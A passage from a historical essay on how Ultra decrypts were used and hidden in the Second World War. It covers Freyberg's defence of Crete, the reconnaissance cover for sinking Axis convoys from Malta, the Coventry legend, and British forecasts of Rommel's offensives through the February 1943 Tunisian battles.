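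Beevor calls the failure to defend the river bed "most astonishing". Geoffrey Cox, an intelligence officer on Crete, called it a tactical blunder. But moving the Greeks would have carried its own risk. On 20 May they killed or captured all 72 parachutists in a detachment that landed near Kastelli. Without the Greeks, Lenihan argues, the Germans could have taken the town unopposed, brought in tanks there and attacked Maleme from the west.

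### The loss of the airfield

The first day went badly for the Germans. Many parachutists dropped among Allied troops, and the attackers suffered more than 1,800 casualties. At Maleme, though, gliders and parachutists landed in the undefended area across the Tavronitis, where they could assemble without coming under fire.

Andrew had trouble reaching his superiors. An official history of his battalion published by the New Zealand Electronic Text Centre describes the radio link to Hargest's headquarters, four miles away, as untrustworthy. During the night the battalion withdrew from Hill 107, mistakenly believing it was too weak to withstand another attack. General Kurt Student, the German airborne commander, said after the war that an organised counter-attack that night or the next morning would probably have routed his exhausted men.

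Early on 21 May a German pilot landed at Maleme and took off again, which showed that the airfield's western edge was no longer under direct fire. Student sent in reinforcements, and about twenty transport aircraft were soon landing every hour. Freyberg had received no news of the previous day's events at Maleme until then.

Two Ultra messages were relevant to Freyberg's next decision. One, OL 389, listed German operations planned for 21 May, including an air landing, an attack on Canea and, if sea conditions allowed, a landing from a group of small ships. Freyberg responded with an order to prepare for a seaborne attack that evening. Meanwhile, two battalions, the 20th and 28th, were due to counter-attack at Maleme. According to NZHistory's *The Controversies*, the historians Beevor and Callum MacDonald accuse Freyberg of fatally delaying that attack because he expected the Germans to come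 by sea.

The other message was OL 394, which Bletchley sent to Cairo at 13.35. It reported that the Germans believed Maleme was usable and the ground to the west clear of opposition. A note on the signal reads "General Freyberg not informed". Freyberg received the warning about ships but apparently not the German report on the airfield. The omission may have mattered less than it seems, because he could see aircraft landing at Maleme from his headquarters above Canea. But the two messages together would have given him a better idea of which threat was more urgent.

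The first flotilla did approach that evening, and the Royal Navy destroyed it about 18 miles north of Canea. The counter-attack failed, and the Germans kept the airfield.

### Beevor's case: Freyberg misread the signals

Beevor argues that Freyberg overestimated the seaborne invasion from the start and then misread OL 389 as a warning of an imminent landing around Canea. Lenihan's summary of the signal supports the second claim, since it mentions Canea in connection with the airborne attack and gives no destination for the ships. Cox, who wrote a paper attacking Beevor's book, conceded that Beevor was probably right about the misreading.

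Cox did not think the misreading caused the loss of the airfield. In his view, nothing in the signal required Freyberg to change the plan for the counter-attack, and Freyberg had already provided for a landing from the sea. NZHistory also treats the Ultra argument as too simple an explanation for the counter-attack's failure, although it attributes serious tactical errors to Freyberg, including leaving the ground beyond the Tavronitis unguarded.

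Freyberg also had some reason to worry that evening. An Australian unit on Crete intercepted low-level German signals, many in plain language, and followed the first flotilla's progress towards the island. So he had a second source for his belief that ships were coming. Neither source showed how little the ships carried. Eight days earlier OL 302 had put the seaborne force at 10,000 men, and he had received no correction.

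Freyberg's fear of a seaborne invasion predated the decrypts Beevor discusses. On 1 May he warned the New Zealand government, in a cable reproduced by NZETC, that no naval force could guarantee Crete against invasion. He had received a British estimate that the Germans had ample troops and shipping for one. A few days later he told Churchill he was "not in the least anxious" about an airborne attack, but would need the navy to stop a landing from the sea. This suggests, as Beevor says, that he worried more about ships than parachutists. The appreciation of 12 May is strong evidence against this, since in it his headquarters told the garrison that the airfields came first and the beaches second.

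Churchill shared Freyberg's fear of a seaborne landing. On 25 May, when the Germans had already flown in thousands of men, he still thought the battle could be won if the navy held off such a landing for three more days.

### Paul Freyberg's case: Wavell forbade him to act

Paul Freyberg claims that his father fully understood the danger. In his account, Dorman-Smith's update on 11 May showed that the whole initial assault would come by air. General Freyberg wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, and he sent Dorman-Smith back with a warning that he could not hold Crete unless London relaxed the rule against acting on Ultra alone. Wavell replied by courier on 13 May that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than endanger the secret.

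Some of this has support. Hinsley told Paul Freyberg that he thought the rules were, if anything, stricter in the spring and summer of 1941 than later. After the battle, a British inquiry led by Brigadier Guy Salisbury-Jones mentioned, at General Freyberg's prompting, an alternative plan for Maleme that he had not carried out. Lenihan finds this persuasive, but the inquiry's reference shows only that Freyberg had another plan, not why he dropped it. Bliss considers the exchange with Wavell impossible to confirm or disprove because the officers on Crete destroyed their secret papers.

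In his biography of his father, Paul Freyberg says that OL 302 changed the general's mind and suggests that it arrived on about 7 May. The numbering of the signals shows that Bletchley sent it on 13 May, so it cannot have prompted a request that Dorman-Smith carried away on the 12th. The version in The Spectator avoids this problem by relying on the briefing of 11 May, but it means that Freyberg wanted to redeploy because of a forecast that was partly wrong, since the first German ships were originally due on the first day, not the third.

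Freyberg's own conduct fits the biography's story poorly. In it, he knew that Crete was lost as soon as Wavell refused. Yet on 16 May he told Wavell that the garrison would give an "excellent account" of itself and that with the navy's help he trusted Crete would be held. He may have been putting on a brave face, as he later said he did in front of his troops. On the same day his headquarters sent every battalion the report based on OL 302, which Bennett thought read "alarmingly like a close paraphrase" of the original. This was a much greater risk than moving a battalion, which he supposedly dared not do for fear of exposing Ultra.

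Other commanders seem to have had more freedom. General Wilson had used Ultra without cover in Greece a few weeks earlier, and Bennett found no evidence that anyone had forbidden it. On Crete, fresh troops could still land at Heraklion on 16 May because the British had arranged the landing before the decrypts arrived.

A move to the Tavronitis also seems unlikely to have betrayed codebreaking. British commanders had expected an airborne attack on Maleme since November 1940. Brigadier Tilbury, then in command on Crete, had identified all three airfields as likely targets, and his troops had practised defending Maleme against parachutists. More men digging in beside an airfield would have looked natural. Wavell and Freyberg may still have read the rule literally, because it made no exception for precautions that a sensible general would take anyway. If so, they gave up ground that they could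 have defended without endangering the source. The secrecy was imperfect in any case, since on 24 May the Germans intercepted a message to Freyberg that attributed its contents to a "most reliable source".

### Bennett's account and the fault in the messages

Bennett acknowledged a personal stake in the dispute, because he had written some of the signals to Freyberg and knew about the others. In 1989 he wrote that Freyberg had a complete outline of Student's plans, and that Ultra seldom gave so full a forecast again. By 1996 he was instead stressing how inexperienced the people at Bletchley had been. Most of them had worn uniform for only a few weeks and did not know military vocabulary. They had decrypted many, but never all, of the German orders for Crete, and he thought too few people had realised this at the time.

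Bennett rejected Beevor's charge that Freyberg was obsessed with the sea, but still blamed him for not protecting the western side of Maleme better. He also thought Crete showed the need for force as well as foreknowledge.

Lenihan goes further and argues that the messages were often misleading, based on documents that anyone can compare. OL 2167 and OL 2168, which stayed close to the German text, were the most accurate. OL 302, which was the fullest and looked the most authoritative, was wrong about the size of the force, the ships, the gliders and one of the main formations. He also finds a signal on 21 May that predicted a landing of two mountain battalions at Heraklion that afternoon, which never took place.

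This evidence explains why Freyberg overestimated the seaborne force better than carelessness or Wavell's alleged refusal does. It does not explain the gap at the Tavronitis, because every version of the German plan put Maleme among the first objectives, and even a general who believed all of OL 302 had reason to fear 12,000 parachutists. None of the messages caused Andrew's battalion to leave Hill 107.

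Knowing the true source would not have helped Freyberg tell decrypts from estimates in the blended text, and it may have made matters worse. In Paul Freyberg's account, his father regarded OL 302 as factual and "obviously authentic" because of where it came from. He was right to trust the decrypted German texts, but he could not tell that he was also trusting an intelligence officer's estimates.

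### A costly German victory

Stuart Milner-Barry of Hut 6 remembered Crete as the greatest disappointment of the war, because the codebreakers had supplied such detailed warning and the Allies had lost anyway. Hinsley said in 1993 that the staff at Bletchley had felt strongly at the time that their work was wasted, but that this view was possibly unfair. He thought the warning had at least helped make the invasion disastrous for the Germans, even though they took the island.

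The losses support his view. Bliss puts German casualties at almost 6,500, of whom 3,352 were killed or missing, and finds that the Allies destroyed or damaged nearly a third of the transport aircraft the Germans used. Student called Crete the graveyard of the German parachutists. Hitler never attempted another airborne operation on that scale. The Allied army had about 1,750 men killed and more than 12,000 captured, and the Royal Navy had some 2,000 killed or wounded.

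Ultra's contribution to the German losses is less certain. Lenihan thinks the battle would have gone the same way without it, since General Weston, Freyberg's predecessor, had ordered the defence of the airfields and Suda Bay before detailed decrypts reached the island. The messages confirmed those dispositions and gave Freyberg the probable date of the attack. He did not pass on the final warning of 19 May to his troops, some of whom still doubted the next morning that the attack would come that day.

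## Hiding the source while sinking Rommel's supply ships

In Paul Freyberg's account, his father left the ground west of Maleme empty because he had no second source to explain a move there. British commanders in the Mediterranean dealt with the same problem at sea by creating a second source. When decrypts gave them the route of an enemy convoy, they sent an aircraft to fly over the ships. The sailors saw the aircraft, so when warships or bombers arrived some hours later, the Italians and Germans had an obvious explanation for how the convoy had been found.

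Rommel's army in Libya depended on ships from Italy for its fuel, vehicles and ammunition, and the British island of Malta lay across the route. At the end of June 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke a machine cipher the Italians used for messages about this shipping. Hinsley finds that the codebreakers then read it regularly and with little delay, and that monthly decrypts rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942.

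### Matapan, March 1941

The British were already using aircraft as cover before they broke the shipping cipher. The Italian navy also had a version of Enigma, and Bletchley attacked it by hand with a method called rodding. *Cryptanalysis of Italian naval codes* recounts that, after three months without success, 19-year-old Mavis Lever found that one message seemed to begin with PERS. Her orders were to stop there, but she went on and got PERSONALE, the Italian for "personal". This confirmed that the Italians were still using the machines and procedures Bletchley knew.

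At the end of March 1941 the Mediterranean Fleet defeated the Italian navy off Cape Matapan in southern Greece. Hinsley thinks a few German and Italian decrypts that arrived in time made the victory possible. To protect this source, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft to a warship's known position before attacking, and the Italians assumed the aircraft had found the ship.

### The Duisburg convoy, November 1941

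According to Defense Media Network, Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the naval commander-in-chief in the Mediterranean, learned from Ultra in early November 1941 that seven supply ships would leave Naples for Tripoli on the 7th. Malta received the information too. The largest ship was the German *Duisburg*, and the convoy carried 389 vehicles and about 17,000 tons of fuel. The British were due to open Operation Crusader, their desert offensive, on 18 November, so the Axis would have to fight it without any supplies the British sank.

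On the afternoon of 8 November the crew of a Maryland, an RAF reconnaissance bomber from Malta, sighted the convoy about 40 miles east of the toe of Italy. At 5.30 that evening Captain William Agnew left Valletta harbour with the two light cruisers and two destroyers of Force K. His lookouts saw the convoy at 12.39 a.m., about 135 miles east of Syracuse. He manoeuvred until the moon was behind the merchant ships, and his gunners opened fire about twenty minutes after the sighting, aiming by radar.

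Two heavy cruisers and ten destroyers guarded the convoy, but many of the Italian officers thought at first that aircraft were attacking. Force K destroyed all seven merchant ships and one destroyer and returned with slight damage. *The Duisburg (Beta) Convoy Battle* explains that the Italians had thought warships could hardly intercept a convoy at night without knowing its exact route and speed. The Maryland gave them reason to think the British had learned both that afternoon.

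The cover still complicates the history of the battle. That account attributes the warning to decrypts of German air force messages, but an editor's note says the historian Alberto Santoni denies this. The attack doesn't show which of them is right, because the Maryland's report is enough to explain why Force K sailed.

Churchill worried that someone had been careless. His biographer Martin Gilbert records in *Churchill and Intelligence* (2011) that Churchill questioned Menzies about a naval signal from Malta that gave details of a convoy. Menzies replied that the signal came from an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information". Gilbert does not name the convoy, but the date suggests that it was this one. If so, a captain who read the signal received a true report of the enemy's position from a source he understood, with nothing to reveal that London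 had known about the sailing beforehand.

There is less evidence about what the Maryland's crew knew. The 1944 rules allowed commanders to give pilots only details that might have come from another source, and Malta probably worked similarly in 1941. Crews needed little explanation for a search east of Sicily, since looking for convoys was part of their job. On the fifth day of Crusader, Churchill told Auchinleck to send Ultra into the battle zone only as statements on Auchinleck's own authority, "with no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence".

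The Italians and Germans found other reasons for the disaster. The Italians court-martialled and dismissed the admiral in charge of the escort, though they later reinstated him. The German naval attaché blamed poor training for night fighting. The Italian ships also lacked the equipment to fight at night, so these explanations were reasonable. The Italian navy then tried sending single ships and small convoys from several ports at once, but Bletchley read those plans as well. When four ships left Naples on 20 November, submarines from Malta torpedoed two of the cruisers protecting them, and the convoy turned back.

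### What the aircraft could check

The flight also protected the attackers from errors in the intelligence. A convoy might sail late or change course after Bletchley had read its orders, and a force relying only on the decrypt could spend the night searching the wrong place. A crew that found the ships could report their position and course that afternoon, so Agnew could act on the sighting without trusting Bletchley or even knowing that it existed. The battalion commanders on Crete had no such way to check the forecasts they received.

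The decrypts and the sighting could still miss important details. According to *November-December 1941, Royal Navy Submarine service all attack in Mediterranean Sea*, an online forum post and so a weak source, the decrypts had not revealed the two heavy cruisers. When Force K's radar picked up their group, the British assumed it consisted of destroyers.

A search that found nothing was harder to interpret. Suppose a decrypted sailing order is right nine times out of ten, and aircrews find seven in ten of the convoys that are there. After one unsuccessful search, the odds that the convoy is there are 0.9 × 0.3 to 0.1, or 27 to 10, a probability of about 73 per cent. An officer who knew about the decrypt would have good reason to send another aircraft, while one who had heard only that a convoy was possible might sensibly give up.

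This check on the intelligence was a by-product of keeping its source secret. The 1944 rules, which USCIB reprints, required reconnaissance before an attack on a target revealed by Ultra, but the aircraft did not have to find anything. The deception could work if the enemy saw the aircraft or could believe that one had been there.

Reconnaissance also could not show why one ship mattered more than another. In late November 1941 a decrypt revealed that two tankers, *Maritza* and *Procida*, were carrying fuel for German aircraft to Benghazi. Churchill telegraphed Cunningham that stopping the ships then approaching the port "may save thousands of lives", and Gilbert records that the British sank both tankers within a day. A pilot could confirm that a tanker was at the position given in his orders, but he had to trust his superiors' judgment that its cargo was worth the danger.

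The RAF relied mainly on pairs of Blenheim bombers that attacked ships at low level in daylight, a tactic the New Zealand history published by NZETC calls extremely hazardous. In one attack it describes, a pilot reported a convoy and his whole squadron took off to bomb it, but the squadron lost one aircraft and achieved no definite result. Three days later, three Marylands found the convoy near Tripoli and left a large troopship on fire. If a decrypt had sent the first pilot to the right place, a history written before 1974 could not have mentioned it.

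### Malta and the shipping losses

Hinsley credits the Italian decrypts with the sinkings that stopped Rommel from resuming his advance before the Crusader offensive of 1941. Before and during Crusader, the share of Axis supply ships sunk by the British rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In the second half of August 1942, just before the battle of Alam Halfa, the British destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41 per cent of the fuel. In October they sank 45 per cent of the cargo. The 1941 percentages count ships and the 1942 ones count cargo, so they are not directly comparable.

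In August the British destroyed a larger share of the fuel than of the cargo as a whole, which fits the idea that they used decrypts to pick out tankers. The difference is only suggestive, because a few ships carried much of the fuel and one lucky hit could change the percentage a good deal.

The British needed Malta as well as decrypts to sink the supply ships, and the best evidence of this comes from the early months of 1942. The losses of 1941 had led the Germans to send more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean, and their attacks neutralised the island. Hinsley judged that this cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. Bletchley was meanwhile reading more and more Italian messages, and the number would not peak until July. The heavy sinkings resumed only after the British had resupplied Malta.

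According to ibiblio's *January to June 1941*, a British official history, Malta was also too weak at the beginning of 1941 to do the Axis convoys serious harm, and it had too few reconnaissance aircraft to follow them. Its regular striking force was a few submarines and one squadron of Swordfish, slow naval biplanes. A squadron of Wellington bombers helped when it had no other work. In the five months to the end of October, forces based on the island sank about 220,000 tons of Axis shipping. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *four victories*, Churchill pressed the First Sea Lord, Admiral Dudley Pound, that autumn to base surface warships at Malta before Crusader. The ships, known as Force K, arrived on 21 October.

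The percentages measure what Ultra, Malta's forces and Italian weaknesses achieved together. Malta's aircrews would have found some convoys without Ultra. It probably mattered most when aircraft were scarce, because commanders could use it to decide where to send the few they had.

Ultra also helped Churchill decide when heavy losses might be worthwhile. When a decrypt reported that a convoy would sail on 6 September 1942, he asked the heads of the navy and air force for "a supreme effort, even at the risk of great sacrifices". The British sank three of its four merchant ships. Decrypts could also show how much damage such attacks had done. On 8 October, codebreakers at Bletchley read that Rommel's tank forces would soon have fuel for only four and a half days of battle.

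### German suspicions and the invented agent in Naples

*Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* quotes the historian R. A. Ratcliff, who found that the Germans admitted several times that the Allies were somehow bombing the most vital supplies bound for North Africa. German investigators focused on whether the Allies had captured machines or documents. They trusted the enormous number of Enigma settings and never tested the system on real radio traffic. The Allies' cover gave the Germans another explanation, but German confidence in Enigma probably did as much to protect the secret.

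According to a popular but unverified story, the British once had to sink a convoy from Naples without sending an aircraft first, and afterwards radioed congratulations to an invented agent in the port, using a cipher they expected the Germans to read. The evidence is weak because the story usually comes without a date, the names of the ships or the text of the message, so it cannot be matched with a particular attack. It is plausible, though, since USCIB lists "manufactured" reports from secret agents among the Allies' methods of cover, and Boniface had also been an invented agent.

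### The price of waiting for cover

The rule about reconnaissance meant that a commander might have to let a convoy go if no reconnaissance aircraft could fly. Documented cases of an attack being forbidden or delayed for this reason are hard to find, and the rule alone does not prove that there were many. An attack that never took place leaves little trace in the records. It is also hard to tell whether the rule was what prevented an attack, because weather that grounded reconnaissance aircraft could also ground bombers, and Malta was short of both types of aircraft in early 1941.

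USCIB concluded after the war that the later rules had protected the source while allowing the greatest possible use of the intelligence. But it was judging its own side's system, and some of its evidence came from 1944 and 1945, when American air commands were attacking so many places that they could sometimes add an Ultra target without special cover. It was harder to provide even one extra flight from Malta in 1941.

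Secrecy could also delay a warning until after the target had moved. *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* quotes John Stubbington's complaint that the route from Bletchley to Bomber Command was "impossibly slow".

### Was Coventry sacrificed?

The best-known claim about the harm caused by secrecy is that Churchill let Coventry burn in the German raid on the night of 14 November 1940, which killed 507 civilians. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces this claim to three books from the 1970s, which contradict one another. Winterbotham wrote that a decrypt naming Coventry arrived at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid and that he telephoned the news to Downing Street. Anthony Cave Brown, in *Bodyguard of Lies*, wrote that Churchill learned of the target two days earlier. William Stevenson, in *A Man Called Intrepid*, added a scene in which the intelligence chief William Stephenson advised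 Churchill not to evacuate the city.

The surviving Air Ministry file gives a much less certain picture. The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"* reproduces a note on what the British knew. On 11 November they heard that a German prisoner had told his room-mate about a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham, planned for between the 15th and the 20th. The same day another source reported a huge operation called Moonlight Sonata. By the 12th, air intelligence expected a heavy attack at the full moon, guided by radio beams, with three alternative target areas.

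Most of the analysts expected the bombers to strike further south. Gilbert (2008) quotes Humphreys, the air intelligence officer at Bletchley who later compiled Freyberg's summary, as having "pretty definite information" that the Germans would attack London and the surrounding counties. The analysts doubted the prisoner's story because it was older. On the 14th the Air Ministry told Churchill that the target was probably near London, but that further information might point to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere.

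One piece of evidence comes closer to the legend. McIver says that early on 12 November R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence, received a decrypt indicating a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. This conflicts with Calvocoressi's statement that Coventry never appeared in Ultra. But nothing in the message linked it to Moonlight Sonata, and no one made the connection. Jones, who received decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, maintained that the three o'clock message did not exist. He remembered travelling home that evening and wondering where the bombers would go.

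Churchill behaved as though he expected the bombers over London. He had set out for the country that afternoon, but turned back when he read the latest intelligence in his car. He sent two of his private secretaries to a deep shelter, telling them they were too young to die, and then waited on the Air Ministry roof for a raid that never came. John Colville, one of the secretaries, wrote in his diary that day that the Air Ministry was struggling to determine the exact target.

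The British also tried to stop the attack. At three o'clock that morning, before they knew the target, the Air Staff had issued orders for a plan called Cold Water. Gilbert says the plan was to rush fire engines and civil defence workers to the target from nearby towns. The Air Staff's note instead lists military measures, including jamming the beams, bombing their transmitters near Cherbourg, patrolling over German airfields and concentrating night fighters and guns against the raiders. Once the beams pointed to Coventry, British bombers went to attack the airfields and about a hundred fighters took off. Churchill had ordered more anti-aircraft guns for the city a week earlier. Gilbert calculates that it had five times as many guns per head as London, though Coventry's much smaller population raises that figure.

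Historians therefore reject the claim that Churchill knowingly sacrificed Coventry. N. E. Evans concluded as early as 1976 that Ultra had given notice only of a large raid and of the radio messages that would precede it. But the story survived. Russell Bowen's CIA-published review of *Bodyguard of Lies* cited the supposed decision not to warn Coventry as an example of the sacrifices made for Ultra. The Week's *History detective* describes hearing the story from people at the top of American intelligence before finding that it was untrue.

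Even if a decrypt had named Coventry, Churchill could have sent extra guns, fighters and fire engines there without revealing Ultra. The British could have explained them by other means, because a prisoner had already mentioned the city and they could detect the German navigation beams. A mass evacuation would have been harder to explain.

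## Forecasting Rommel from his orders, 1941 to 1943

On land, Allied intelligence officers used decrypts to predict when and where General Erwin Rommel would attack. This was harder than predicting the movements of an Italian convoy, which usually sailed to Tripoli if ordered there and could be checked by an aircraft from Malta. Between 1941 and 1943, the officers used genuine German messages to make some very accurate forecasts and some that were badly wrong.

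### The offensive of spring 1941

Rommel landed in Libya in February 1941 to support the Italians, whom the British had just defeated. He had part of one German division, and a second, the 15th Panzer Division, would not be complete until May. His superiors in Berlin wanted him to wait for it before any large operation. On 2 March General Wavell told London that a big German attack was unlikely before the end of the summer, because of the risk to shipping, the long supply route and the coming heat. Rommel attacked before the end of March and reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April.

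Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* (1978), blames the surprise on Rommel's character. He argues that the codebreakers accurately recorded the orders sent to Rommel, but that Rommel did not always obey them and sometimes abandoned his own stated intentions when he saw an opening. This explanation probably overstates the role of the decrypts. Hinsley finds that the only Enigma traffic Bletchley could read from the desert that spring belonged to the German air force, so the codebreakers could have seen the army's orders to Rommel only if someone had repeated them in an air force message.

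Wavell expected a delay mostly because of German supply limits. He worked out what a prudent general could do with the ships and lorries available, but Rommel was willing to outrun his supplies. Better intelligence about German stocks would have strengthened Wavell's case for this mistaken forecast.

### Churchill presses Wavell to attack

At the beginning of May the codebreakers read a report on the German position by General Friedrich Paulus, whom Berlin had sent to Africa to restrain Rommel. Churchill had sent this decrypt to Wavell in full, adding, "Presume you realize authoritative character of this information." According to Gilbert, he thought the German text more impressive than a paraphrase. Paulus described the troops as "thoroughly exhausted" and able only to hold the ground they had won at Tobruk until the 15th Panzer Division and other reinforcements arrived. He also forbade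 any advance beyond Sollum, on the frontier, except for reconnaissance.

Churchill wanted Wavell to strike before the Germans recovered. In Operation Brevity, which began on 15 May, British troops took the Halfaya Pass and several frontier posts but gave up most of their gains within two days. The Germans recaptured the pass later that month. For Operation Battleaxe, a month after Brevity, Wavell had more than 200 new tanks that Churchill had rushed through the Mediterranean. The attackers drove into well-placed anti-tank guns, lost about 90 tanks in three days and retreated. Churchill then replaced Wavell with General Auchinleck.

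The decrypt was authoritative about the state of Rommel's army at the start of May, but by mid-June his men had had six weeks to rest and the reinforcements had arrived. Paulus was also writing about whether the troops could advance, and troops too tired to take Tobruk might still hold a pass with dug-in guns. The passages Churchill singled out did not suggest otherwise. Paulus also had a reason to stress the troops' exhaustion, since his job was to hold Rommel back.

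Forecasts in 1942 were mixed. Rommel surprised the British again on 21 January, while Bletchley could not read his army's Enigma. Before the battle of Gazala, Hinsley says, army and air force decrypts gave a month's notice of an attack towards the end of May. Gilbert records that a message of 2 May showed Rommel would have fuel for 38 days of tank operations by 1 June. Churchill urged Auchinleck to attack first, but Auchinleck thought he was not ready. Rommel attacked on 26 May and won a major victory. The British had known roughly when he would attack, but they had found nothing in Ultra about how he meant to fight.

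### Alam Halfa, August 1942

That summer Rommel advanced to El Alamein, about 60 miles west of Alexandria. From 17 August, decrypts gave the approximate date of his next offensive and, for once, his exact operational plan, which was to break through the minefields at the southern end of the British line and then swing north behind it. *The Battle Develops*, a chapter of the New Zealand official history, describes a tight timetable in which his tanks were to gather at dusk, drive up to 40 miles in the dark and be facing the Eighth Army's rear defences by dawn.

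This plan was Rommel's own, whereas the orders of spring 1941 had come from superiors who wanted him to wait. By August 1942, according to *Axis and Allied Plans* in the same New Zealand history, Hitler and the German General Staff neither helped him much nor interfered much. He had no orders to defy, and the approach march gave him few chances to improvise.

The date of the attack was less certain. Churchill visited the Alam Halfa positions on 20 August, when decrypts suggested an attack on the 25th, and had General Wilson prepare a defence line for Cairo and the Suez Canal. Later decrypts showed that the British had a few more days, and Rommel attacked on the night of the 30th.

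General Bernard Montgomery had taken command of the Eighth Army on 13 August, four days before the first of these decrypts. He immediately ruled out further retreat and asked for a fresh division to hold the Alam Halfa ridge, which lay across the path of any force turning north behind his line. Auchinleck's staff had recognised the importance of the ridge in July. Ultra therefore confirmed a decision Montgomery had already made from the map, and it let him prepare for one German plan instead of several.

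The minefields delayed Rommel's tanks, and he turned north sooner than he had intended, towards the guns on and around the ridge. He gave up the attack on 2 September. Hinsley thinks he did so because the British had sunk so much of his fuel at sea, and that they did not beat him on the battlefield even though they knew his plans.

Montgomery's standing still rose. In his memoirs, excerpted in the online compilation *Second Battle of Alamein*, he wrote that the battle had delayed his own offensive but that its "dividend in other respects had been tremendous". His soldiers had heard beforehand what Rommel would do and then watched him do it. Few of them knew about Ultra, so they credited their general's judgment, and Montgomery could not correct them in his memoirs because Ultra was still secret when the book was published in 1958. The few officers on his staff who knew the source had seen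 Rommel follow a plan they had read about a fortnight before, which gave them a good reason to trust the next such forecast, although it was only one case.

### What the Allies expected in Tunisia

In November 1942 the Allies landed in Morocco and Algeria. The Germans rushed an army to Tunisia under General Hans-Jürgen von Arnim, and Rommel retreated there from Libya that winter. Eisenhower commanded the Allied forces from Algiers. Under him, General Kenneth Anderson of the British First Army ran the front, with British troops in the north, French in the centre and General Lloyd Fredendall's American II Corps in the south. The armies faced each other along a mountain ridge called the Eastern Dorsal. From north to south, its main passes were at Pichon, Fondouk, Faïd and Maïzila. The town of Gafsa lay further south-west.

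Ultra was patchier in Tunisia than it had been in Egypt. Hinsley says Bletchley read the German army's traffic with Rome only after considerable delay, first broke the key used within the army in Tunisia in February 1943, and broke it only irregularly after that. First Army's own radio interception also did poorly. Its principal officer worked at Constantine, at least 150 miles behind the front, where he could not pick up enough useful traffic.

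In early 1943, as in 1941, people who read about German supply problems doubted that the Germans could attack in strength. On 5 January Churchill told the chiefs of staff he was "pretty sure", from decrypts, that the Germans in Tunisia lacked the transport for a large, deep thrust. Eisenhower's intelligence staff similarly concluded that the Germans could pursue only limited objectives and that a large-scale attack was unlikely. James Holland's *Together We Stand* puts Axis deliveries at the two main ports at 40,000 to 50,000 tons a month, against a goal of 60,000, and Holland thinks the staff's conclusion was fairly reasonable. By 13 February, however, von Arnim had 105,000 men and more than 200 tanks.

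The Allies had some evidence of where the Germans might attack. On 24 January Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, the German commander in the Mediterranean, ordered von Arnim to avoid any large offensive in the north that would tie down his reserves. Further south, a mobile force built around the headquarters of the 21st Panzer Division would drive towards Tébessa, the Allied base just inside Algeria. Ultra reflected these intentions but suggested that they were not firm. *Axis Initiative in February 1943* summarises an Allied estimate from early February that the German tanks would threaten Sbeïtla, the town behind Faïd, and perhaps Maktar further north.

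Brigadier Eric Mockler-Ferryman, Eisenhower's British intelligence chief, eventually concluded that the main attack would come in the north. According to David Lippman, who writes for Warfare History Network, Mockler-Ferryman told Eisenhower to expect it there, with a feint in the south. *The Battle of Kasserine Pass* (Evans, 2016), a student monograph from the US Army's staff college, gives the expected route as through Fondouk, then north against the flank of the British corps.

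It is uncertain which decrypts persuaded Mockler-Ferryman. Evans says no one knows exactly what the SLUs passed to Eisenhower and Anderson. But the known position of the 10th Panzer Division must have influenced him a good deal. The division had moved from the northern front to the Kairouan area, opposite the French and close to Fondouk.

Other officers read the signs differently. *The Enemy Strikes at U.S. II Corps*, a chapter of George Howe's official US Army history (1957), gives two of their forecasts.

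| Who made the forecast | Main attack | Secondary attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mockler-Ferryman, Eisenhower's headquarters | North, through Fondouk | Feint in the south |
| Colonel B. A. Dickson, II Corps | Gafsa, from the south-east | Pichon or Pont-du-Fahs, in the north |
| War Department, Washington | From Sfax towards Tébessa | From Kairouan, west and north-west |
| What the Germans did | Sidi Bou Zid, through Faïd and Maïzila | Gafsa, to follow |

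Dickson's forecast was closer than Mockler-Ferryman's, though he also named the wrong place. The War Department's forecast was the closest, since Faïd lies on the way from Sfax to Tébessa.

Fondouk was also a reasonable guess. Howe shows that von Arnim meant to send the 10th Panzer Division north after the first battle, to seize the passes at Fondouk and Pichon and roll up the Allied line beyond them. A genuine message could have described this plan without saying when it would happen.

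The German plan was also changing. The Axis high command in Rome had first ordered an attack on Gafsa under Rommel. Kesselring, Rommel and von Arnim met on 9 February, just as reconnaissance reported that American units were leaving Gafsa. Rommel and von Arnim decided to attack Sidi Bou Zid first and Gafsa second. They bargained over who would have which tanks, then met again on the 13th to settle the details. The codebreakers could learn what the generals had agreed only if someone then sent it in a radio message that Bletchley could read in time.

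### The attack at Sidi Bou Zid

Eisenhower visited II Corps on 13 February to review its positions with Anderson and Fredendall, and judged the positions as good as they could be until an attack developed. That night he drove forward to Sidi Bou Zid, a village on the plain west of the Faïd pass, and got back to Tébessa a little before daylight. First Army had meanwhile warned the whole line from Pont-du-Fahs to Gafsa to expect an attack on 14 February. Howe, writing long before Ultra became public in 1974, does not explain how First Army knew. The warning was right about the day but gave the men at Faïd no reason to think they would be the ones attacked.

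They had evidence of their own. A strong wind that evening drowned out most sounds, but listeners on the hills near the pass heard faint tank engines to the east and reported them. Their commanders alerted all units and sent the supply vehicles back to Sbeïtla.

The Germans came through the Faïd pass at about 6.30 the next morning. The 10th Panzer Division, which was supposed to be waiting opposite Fondouk, led the attack with 110 tanks and a company of heavy Tigers. The 21st Panzer Division, with 91 tanks, came through Maïzila about 20 miles to the south and circled to strike from the south-west. The Americans had prepared an artillery barrage for the Faïd pass, but early in the fighting the Germans knocked out the tank whose radio linked the forward company to its commander, and no one called for the barrage.

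A reserve of about 40 American tanks drove out to meet the attack and lost about half its strength by midday. Fredendall had stationed infantry on two hills too far apart to support each other, and the Germans surrounded both. By nightfall they held the village. The Americans had lost 44 tanks and most of their artillery, with 6 men killed, 22 wounded and 134 missing.

### Why Anderson kept his reserve

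The best Allied reserve in central Tunisia was Combat Command B of the US 1st Armored Division, a mixed force with 110 of the division's 202 medium tanks. Anderson kept it near Maktar, under his own control, where it could meet an attack through Fondouk or Pichon.

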